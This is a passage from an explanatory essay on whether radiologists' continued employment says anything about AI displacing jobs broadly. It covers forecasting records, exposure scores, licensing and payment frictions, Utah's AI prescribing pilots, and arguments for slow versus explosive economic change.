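Chance of wide displacement, given that radiologists still have jobs = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.40

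Ten years of healthy employment reduce the probability only from 50% to 40%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Chance radiologists still have jobs in 2026 if wide displacement is coming | Chance if it isn't | Revised chance of wide displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 85% | 90% | 49% |

A real canary belongs in the top row because it rarely survives gas. Radiologists belong there only if AI on its way to displacing most workers would almost certainly have displaced them by 2026. Some facts support this. Radiologists' images were digital, the archives were full of examples, and companies had brought more than a thousand products to market.

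The reasons for a lower row seem better. For most CT and MRI scans, the software wasn't good enough to replace a radiologist during those ten years, so radiologists had hardly faced competition from it. Licensing and payment rules also protect radiologists better than most workers, so what happened to them is weak evidence about other jobs. The choice of row also depends on when someone expects displacement. Someone who expects it by 2030 should have seen signs of it by now, and might choose the 30% row. For someone who expects it in 2050, 85% may be closer.

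With the 60% and 90% figures, if radiologists had lost their jobs, the chance of wide displacement would have risen from 50% to 80%, a far bigger change than their survival produces. Gans says the opposite, that survival is the more reliable signal and decline the more ambiguous one.

Herpfer, the Virginia economist, draws a more limited lesson. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably "reasonably safe" in the medium run as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work. The radiology case supports that claim, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the leap is.

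Another problem is that people choose which case to cite. Technology executives brought up radiology several times at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and a White House paper on AI and the economy mentioned it, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The case appeals to people partly because a famous prediction about it failed. Someone who wanted an alarming example could have chosen telemarketers, whose jobs fell by 50.9% between 2008 and 2018, though mostly because of caller ID and "do not call" registries.

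More cases would add limited evidence because they may not be independent. If ten professions had each survived, and each counted as independent evidence with the 60% and 90% figures, the chance of wide displacement would fall from 50% to below 2%. But they may all have survived because AI wasn't yet good enough, in which case ten survivals would be hardly better evidence than one.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

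Forecasters who discounted every bold claim about AI because Hinton's prediction failed would have made large errors in recent years. In September 2025, Datta and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models "fall far short of radiologists", but within two months the best score on their test had risen from 30% to 51%.

Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. The best model got about 50%. Experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one.

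The largest such test is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than Hinton's.

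The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The pattern resembles radiology's, though a handful of questions can't establish a rule. A model can score well on a mathematics test as soon as its developers have trained it, while carbon capture needs factories, money and permits. People may tend to underestimate capability and overestimate deployment. If so, discounting all technology forecasts equally would make them underestimate capability even more.

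Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those who contradicted Hinton deserve somewhat less credit for being right, because "radiologists will keep their jobs" is close to a no-change forecast, and such forecasts usually come true.

### Expert panels and exposure scores

Surveying many experts is more systematic than quoting one, but the answers change a lot from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AI that matches humans in all areas was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The paper leaves open whether the experts were learning from events or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

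Asking the same people repeatedly helps to tell these apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of one such panel, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure stood at an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which almost matched that forecast with more than seven months to go.

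Exposure scores estimate how much AI could affect a job, rather than when it will. Researchers list the tasks in an occupation, rate how far AI could do or speed up each one, and combine the ratings. The score depends heavily on how they combine them. For radiologists, a simple count of tasks gives a far lower score than weighting each task by the time it takes.

These scores predict fairly well where people use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares several with Anthropic's data on AI use in 756 occupations. The standard score had a correlation of 0.64 with actual use, and the best alternative reached 0.69. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation (0.64²), and the rest presumably includes much of what mattered in radiology, such as rules and payment. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) separates what workers could be doing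 with AI from what they are doing, and warns that ratings of what they could be doing go out of date quickly as models improve.

The scores are worse at predicting job losses. Frank and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), compared a decade of scores and found that they agree only weakly and sometimes point in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination was useful but explained only 29.8% of the variation between occupations.

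People also misread these scores as employment forecasts. In a widely cited study, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation over about two decades. Handel calculates that an occupation would have to shrink by about 25% per decade to lose that share of its jobs in 20 years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of all jobs, shrank that fast. These figures don't disprove the estimate, which describes what machines could do, but they show how unusual such rapid job losses would be.

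The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts jobs directly, by combining population, economic growth and research on each occupation's technology. Handel checked its projections for occupations that writers on automation had named as vulnerable:

| Change in jobs, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Lawyers | +13.0% | +8.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
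| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the named occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The predicted total was nearly perfect because large errors cancelled out. The forecasts for individual occupations, which matter to someone choosing a career, were poor. The Bureau attributed most of the programmers' decline to companies moving work abroad, so even a perfect forecast of AI would have missed it. The article's 2022 forecast for radiology, that replacement would be "gradual and far from realized by 2026", was good.

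The Bureau of Labor Statistics still projects gradual change. It expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, and office and administrative support to lose 3.9% of its jobs, or about 762,000. The past decade gives little reason to doubt such projections in aggregate, but Handel's data end in 2019, before language models were widely used.

### From capability to deployment

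A forecaster who believes that AI will soon be able to do some task, such as document review, can use the radiology case as a checklist. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers may read hundreds of thousands of emails to decide which are relevant and which are confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. The probabilities below are illustrative.

1. State the capability so that it could turn out false. By the end of 2027, on cases new to it, a language model will miss no more relevant documents than lawyers do and flag no more irrelevant ones. Current trends make this very likely, say 95%.
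2. Define deployment separately, with its own date. By the end of 2029, software will make the decision on most documents in large lawsuits, and no lawyer will read them individually.
3. Work out what errors cost and who would notice them. Handing over a confidential e-mail can damage a case. But lawyers can check a random sample of the software's decisions and estimate its error rate, which is little comfort to a patient whose own cancer it missed.
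4. Find out who has to sign. Federal rules require a lawyer to sign the response to a request for documents, but not to have read every page. One signature can therefore cover a million decisions, while each mammogram needs its own reader. Give courts a 90% chance of accepting the method if the software is good enough.
5. Follow the money. A firm that bills by the hour loses income when review gets faster, and the client keeps the saving. Large clients can insist or take the work elsewhere, so the chance that they make firms switch might be 70%.
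6. Look up how fast similar tools spread. Computer-aided detection spread to most Medicare mammograms within a few years of Medicare paying more for it, while the AI eye test was still rare five years after its authorisation. If everything else is in place, a 60% chance of reaching most large lawsuits by 2029 seems reasonable.

Multiplying these gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 36%. Being certain about the capability would raise the result only to 38%, so the forecaster should spend the next hour finding out how clients pay for document review rather than reading about another benchmark.

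Multiplying probabilities can mislead a forecaster because each added step lowers the result. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and success on one step often makes the next more likely. For example, clients have a stronger reason to insist on software if it is excellent. With 85% for the clients and 80% for the speed, the result for all the steps is 58%. If the result is far below the record of similar tools, the forecaster has probably counted the same doubt twice.

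Forecasters need another calculation to estimate the effect on jobs. Handel cites research by Remus and Levy in which document review took up about 4% of lawyers' billed hours. If software did all of it, lawyers would need about 4% more of their other work to keep their total hours the same. People hired only to review documents could still lose their jobs, much as remote radiologists are more exposed to job loss than those in hospitals. But this research predates language models that could draft contracts. If AI also halved the time needed for another 40% of lawyers' hours, firms would need about 32% more work to keep everyone busy.

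## Which frictions would slow transformative AI

An AI able to do most human work could be transformative, meaning it could change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, but only if people used it. In radiology, use has lagged well behind what software can do. A more capable AI would remove some of the reasons for that lag, and others come from laws and payment rules that don't apply to most jobs.

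### Three questions for each friction

A friction is anything that delays or prevents the use of an AI system that can already do the task. To judge whether a friction would slow a much more capable AI, a forecaster can ask whether greater capability removes it, whether a law or contract imposes it, and whether people can use AI where the friction doesn't apply. The table applies these questions to the explanations for why AI did not replace radiologists.

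| | Does greater capability remove it? | Does a law or contract impose it? | Can people use AI where it doesn't apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Mostly, though buyers still need local tests | No | Yes, where mistakes show up quickly |
| Narrow coverage | Yes | No, though separate approvals for each finding prolong it | Yes |
| Human misuse of advice | Only if AI works alone | Partly, where the law requires a human | Yes, in work that needs no human check |
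| Approval and licensing | It helps with approval but not licensing | Yes | Yes, in most jobs |
| Liability | Partly | Yes | Partly, where mistakes are cheap |
| Payment | No, but it raises the reward for changing the rules | Yes | Yes, where the user keeps the savings |
| Task mix | Yes, except for physical tasks | Rarely | Partly, if companies redesign the job |
| Demand | It isn't a friction | No | – |

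Distribution shift and narrow coverage are limits on what AI can do, so an AI able to do most human work would have largely overcome both. Some delay would remain, because buyers can't tell whether a model works on their own data until someone has tried it. A programmer with automatic tests may find out in minutes, while a hospital may wait a year to learn which of the women it screened had cancer.

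Greater capability does less to change how people use AI advice. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI was more accurate than most of them, but on average it still didn't help. A better AI avoids this problem only by working alone, which the law often forbids for scans but which is normal elsewhere. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of decisions about whether content breaks the rules at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. No licence or fee prevents this, and the company can restore a post that the software wrongly removed.

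Evidence that an AI works can persuade regulators to approve it, but can't get it a doctor's licence. Greater accuracy also doesn't change payment rules that cover only a doctor's reading. Improving the AI only partly reduces the liability problem, because a better AI causes fewer claims but a single fault can still affect every customer.

Mousa says better models alone can't remove hurdles such as patient counselling, malpractice risk and accreditation. AI may well learn to counsel patients, however, even though many people assume that task is safe from it. One commenter on West's article would rather deal with Claude than with any doctor they have met, because it has no time pressure and endless patience, but that is one person's preference.

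Extra demand leads people to use AI more, so it isn't a friction. It protects jobs only while each extra scan needs some human work, so it would not protect them if AI did the whole job.

### Whether other jobs have the same protection

West argues that radiology is a poor guide to other jobs because the law protects it so heavily. Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, providers can't bill for an AI radiologist, and, he says, malpractice insurance doesn't cover one. He concludes that people with this much protection have reasonable job security, but that few jobs are like theirs. He therefore thinks radiologists' survival is no reason to dismiss research that finds AI is already lowering wages elsewhere.

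The commenter titotal replied that patients were never going to buy readings themselves, and that the realistic threat is a hospital sending its scans to an AI company. West answered that the key issue is whether the user has a licence. For example, the first product in his sample is meant for neurovascular specialists or people with similar training.

Titotal also suggested that AI reading may be illegal because it doesn't work well enough. West accepted that the products are probably no more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, but noted that American businesses can't supply glasses without an optometrist's examination either. In his view, a product doesn't have to be very risky to be judged too risky to sell freely.

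Titotal's second objection fits most of the decade, because on CT and MRI the software's limits slowed AI adoption more than the rules did. West's claim about insurance is also too strong, since the known AI exclusions are not in malpractice policies. But his conclusion partly holds, because if radiologists kept their jobs because the software was too limited, their experience is no guide to jobs that software can do well enough.

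Another commenter, NickLaing, expects other professions to fight just as hard, so that AI will need the consent of the people it replaces. The share of workers with a licence is one rough measure of their power to refuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts that share at 21.6%.

| Occupation group | Workers (millions) | Share with a licence |
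|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 10.4 | 71.3% |
| Legal | 1.9 | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 9.5 | 48.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 8.5 | 16.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.7 | 6.4% |
| All workers | 163.5 | 21.6% |

The last two groups in the table do much of the work that AI can already access through a computer. Together they have about 23 million workers, about 8% of whom hold a licence.

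Even 21.6% probably overstates the share of workers who are as protected as radiologists. It includes people whose current job doesn't require the licence they hold, and a licence may reserve only part of a job for licence holders, as in document review. But the figure leaves out other protections, such as union contracts, and licensing can spread. Only 5% of American workers held a licence in the 1950s, according to the R Street Institute (2026), and workers who feel threatened by AI might get new rules passed.

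### AI research inside AI companies

An AI company that uses its own model to write code is the developer, the buyer and the user at once. It doesn't need a licence or bill an insurer, and it keeps whatever it saves. It can also test most of the model's work before a customer sees it.

Anthropic has adopted AI much faster than hospitals have. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code that they copied into their own files. By mid-2026 they had agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude writes 80% of the company's production code (Stan, 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). Each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

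These two figures don't fit together well. If each engineer now produces eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the engineer still writes 1.6 times as much without Claude as before, which seems unlikely. The figures may cover different periods or count code differently. Eight times as much code also doesn't mean eight times as much progress in AI.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is a more useful measure. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. (The section on forecasting gives shorter times because it uses a stricter standard, that the model completes the task 80% of the time.) Favaro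 and Clark also report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, though people still supply the goal.

Experiments also take computing time, which AI can't shorten by writing code faster. Suppose a research project needs six weeks of human work and then four weeks of computing. If AI did the human work instantly, the project would still take four weeks, making it only 2.5 times as fast. AI could help further by designing experiments that need less computing, but it is harder to check whether an experiment is well chosen than whether code passes a test.

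### Prescribing in Utah

Prescribing drugs is restricted to licensed people as strictly as reporting scans is, but Utah is loosening the rules in stages. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

The first pilot opened to patients in January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how a chatbot from the company Doctronic confirms who the patient is, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. The chatbot can then renew any of about 190 drugs or pass the patient to a doctor. A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase, but in the second the chatbot can send renewals straight to the pharmacist.

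The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh check for side effects and drug interactions. Its chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state's AI office continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list and now requires Doctronic to complete 250 renewals within each group of drugs before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

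A second pilot, run by Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires doctors to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are renewed, and to agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Doctors review the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. After that, they review only monthly random samples. These reviews should catch a program that often makes mistakes, but could easily miss a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 included no dangerous renewals, and a 29% chance that the full 1,250 included none.

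In October, Utah let an AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's app costs from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and prescribes creams and gels to adults whose acne isn't severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. (The state's own description has two doctors approving each prescription in the first stage.)

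In Utah, every prescription at every stage goes out under the licence of a named doctor, and the company has to insure itself against the AI's mistakes. Unlike federal mammography rules, however, Utah's later stages don't require the doctor to look at each case first, so one doctor can be responsible for thousands of decisions.

The state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked.

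Still, Utah went from AI prescription renewals to first prescriptions by AI in nine months. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 more proposals and a possible physician's licence for AI, which would involve FDA-evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency". Licensing rules can evidently loosen quickly when a government wants them to, at least for tasks with much lower stakes than diagnosing breast cancer.

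### Physical work

About 48 million Americans, or 30% of workers, have jobs in construction, production, transport, repair, farming, food preparation or cleaning, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In each of these groups, fewer than one in five workers holds a licence. The main friction in these jobs is that an AI needs a machine to do the work. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but it has to build, install and maintain every robot.

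If one robot could replace one of these workers, and factories made a million robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would need six years to make enough. If they made only 100,000 in the first year, they would need nine. A more capable AI could shorten this by designing cheaper robots or running the factories better, but materials and construction would still take time.

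Distribution shift may also last longer in physical work. No two building sites are the same, and a robot that drops a patient can't undo the mistake. Interventional radiologists and the technologists who position patients in the scanner therefore have some protection from automation that radiologists working from home lack.

### The limit set by unautomated tasks

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the time a job requires, does that part instantly, and leaves the rest to a person. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − a hours, so:

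Largest possible output per worker, compared with before = 1 / (1 − a)

This is the reciprocal of the labour formula for radiologists. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

| Share of work time automated | Output per worker, at most |
|---|---|
| 36% | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
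| 99% | 100 times |

If AI did a hospital radiologist's image reading perfectly, that radiologist would be in the first row. The increase in output would be smaller if the AI took time or someone had to check its work. If AI did 90% of a job at ten times human speed, output would rise to only 5.3 times its original level, because the AI's share would still take 9% of the original time and the human's share would take another 10%.

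Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating 90% of the work can raise output at most tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises that limit tenfold again. An economy could therefore look almost unchanged until shortly before output rose sharply. A small legal requirement could also greatly limit the gain. If a doctor must still spend one minute on a report that used to take ten, output per doctor can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI gets.

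The formula assumes that the unautomated tasks are essential and take as long as before. But companies may drop some or find a way around them. When the Baltimore hospital gave up film, for example, doctors stopped making many of their visits to the radiology department. The limit also disappears if AI does every task, and output then depends on inputs such as chips, energy and machines.

### The arguments for slow and fast change

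The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They expect adoption to be slower still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, AI would transform the economy over decades, even if the models improved quickly.

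Narayanan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, also says he knows of no task at which radiologists beat AI, even though the number of radiologists is growing. That claim is too strong, since three senior radiologists still outperformed the best abdominal CT software. Narayanan wonders whether economists are missing something when they treat a job as a bundle of tasks. He asks whether people could split their own jobs into tasks that, once automated, would leave nothing to do. He suspects that most would say no, and that they think it's possible for other jobs because they know less about them. Hinton made that mistake when he based his idea of radiology on one former student.

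Economists make a similar argument about "weak links", the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As automation makes some tasks very cheap, more of the economy's spending goes to the rest, and the rate at which those improve determines the pace of growth. The price of computing, for example, has fallen enormously since the 1960s, but average incomes have grown far more slowly than that price has fallen.

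Benefits may also arrive late because companies have to train staff and redesign their work first. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* calls this pattern the productivity J-curve and uses it to explain mixed results from 2025. A Danish study found modest productivity gains and no rise in wages. Economists at JPMorgan saw no clear link between an industry's AI use and its productivity growth, but economists at the St. Louis Fed found one. If the J-curve is right, small early effects don't mean that later effects will be small.

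The case for fast change starts with AI research, which has the fewest frictions. If AI could do all of it, the number of researchers would depend on the supply of chips instead of people, and each better model could help build the next. In September 2026, ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that leading laboratories thought this was near. Anthropic has not reached that point and doesn't consider it inevitable. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reports that people building AI fear a violent acceleration.

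Growth models extend the argument to the whole economy. Normally a country can build machines much faster than it can add workers, so each extra machine is worth less. If AI can replace workers, the country can add both, and some of the extra output can pay for research that makes both more productive. For example, if the first doubling of output takes five years and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the tenth takes less than two years.

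In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find it plausible that AI that could broadly replace human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, though they don't think high confidence in this is justified. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive.

The two sides can agree on the mathematics. Aghion and his co-authors also get explosive growth in their model if AI automates enough of the work of producing ideas. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people will remain necessary for some essential task, and for how long. Radiology supports those who expect slow change in licensed services, where one required human step can limit the whole process. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, where a company can drop a human step as soon as it trusts the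 software. AI could therefore improve very quickly while hospitals change slowly.

### Adoption and young workers in 2026

Business adoption in 2026 looks more like slow diffusion. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In a Gallup survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. If those daily users each saved a tenth of their working time and nobody else saved any, they would save about 1.6% of all working hours. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

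AI use differs greatly between industries, however. More than 60% of computing and publishing companies use AI. Few computing workers have a licence, which fits West's argument, but these companies also understand the technology better and already do most of their work on computers.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little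 exposure to AI.

If AI is responsible for the American and French results, companies seem to be responding by hiring fewer beginners, which would show up only slowly in total employment. A weaker economy could also hurt beginners first, and the Canadian result makes that explanation harder to dismiss. Either way, the effects are far from transformative. *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that wide adoption could displace 6% to 7% of American workers, or roughly 10 or 11 million people. That would be a serious shock, but it is far less than most human work.

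The argument for fast change doesn't require ordinary companies to change much before AI research speeds up, so none of these figures tests it very well. Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is better evidence for it. The strongest evidence would be AI companies making faster progress without a matching increase in staff or chips, which a count of lines of code can't show.

### Frictions that protect people

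A friction works as a safeguard if it stops harmful uses of AI more often than useful ones. Requiring evidence before approval does this fairly well, although the FDA approved computer-aided detection before anyone knew it wouldn't help. Liability can also be a safeguard, because a harmful product costs its maker more than a safe one if patients can discover and prove the mistake. Local testing protects patients from software that fails on a hospital's own scanners.

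Licensing is a cruder safeguard because it keeps out good software as well as bad. It also protects the incomes of licence holders. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which wants states to license AI, told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from economic fears among doctors and other health workers. The Utah board's concern about blood thinners shows that some opposition is about safety. Licensing also gives patients someone to hold responsible, and Utah has kept that protection by requiring a named doctor and insurance.

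Human review protects patients less than it appears to, because people miss errors that the software misses. Utah's care pathway pilots, including Nolla's, have a more useful rule. After a severe injury or critical failure, the AI can no longer work alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Payment rules protect patients least, because a fee that covers only a doctor's reading blocks accurate and inaccurate software equally.

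AI research has almost none of these outside safeguards. A company that let its models build their successors would not need a medical board's approval, and customers might not discover a hidden fault until they were using the new model. Any delay for safety would have to come from the company itself, an agreement among companies or a new law. Stan reports that Anthropic has called for a global mechanism for pausing AI development, which would deliberately add a friction that AI research now lacks.
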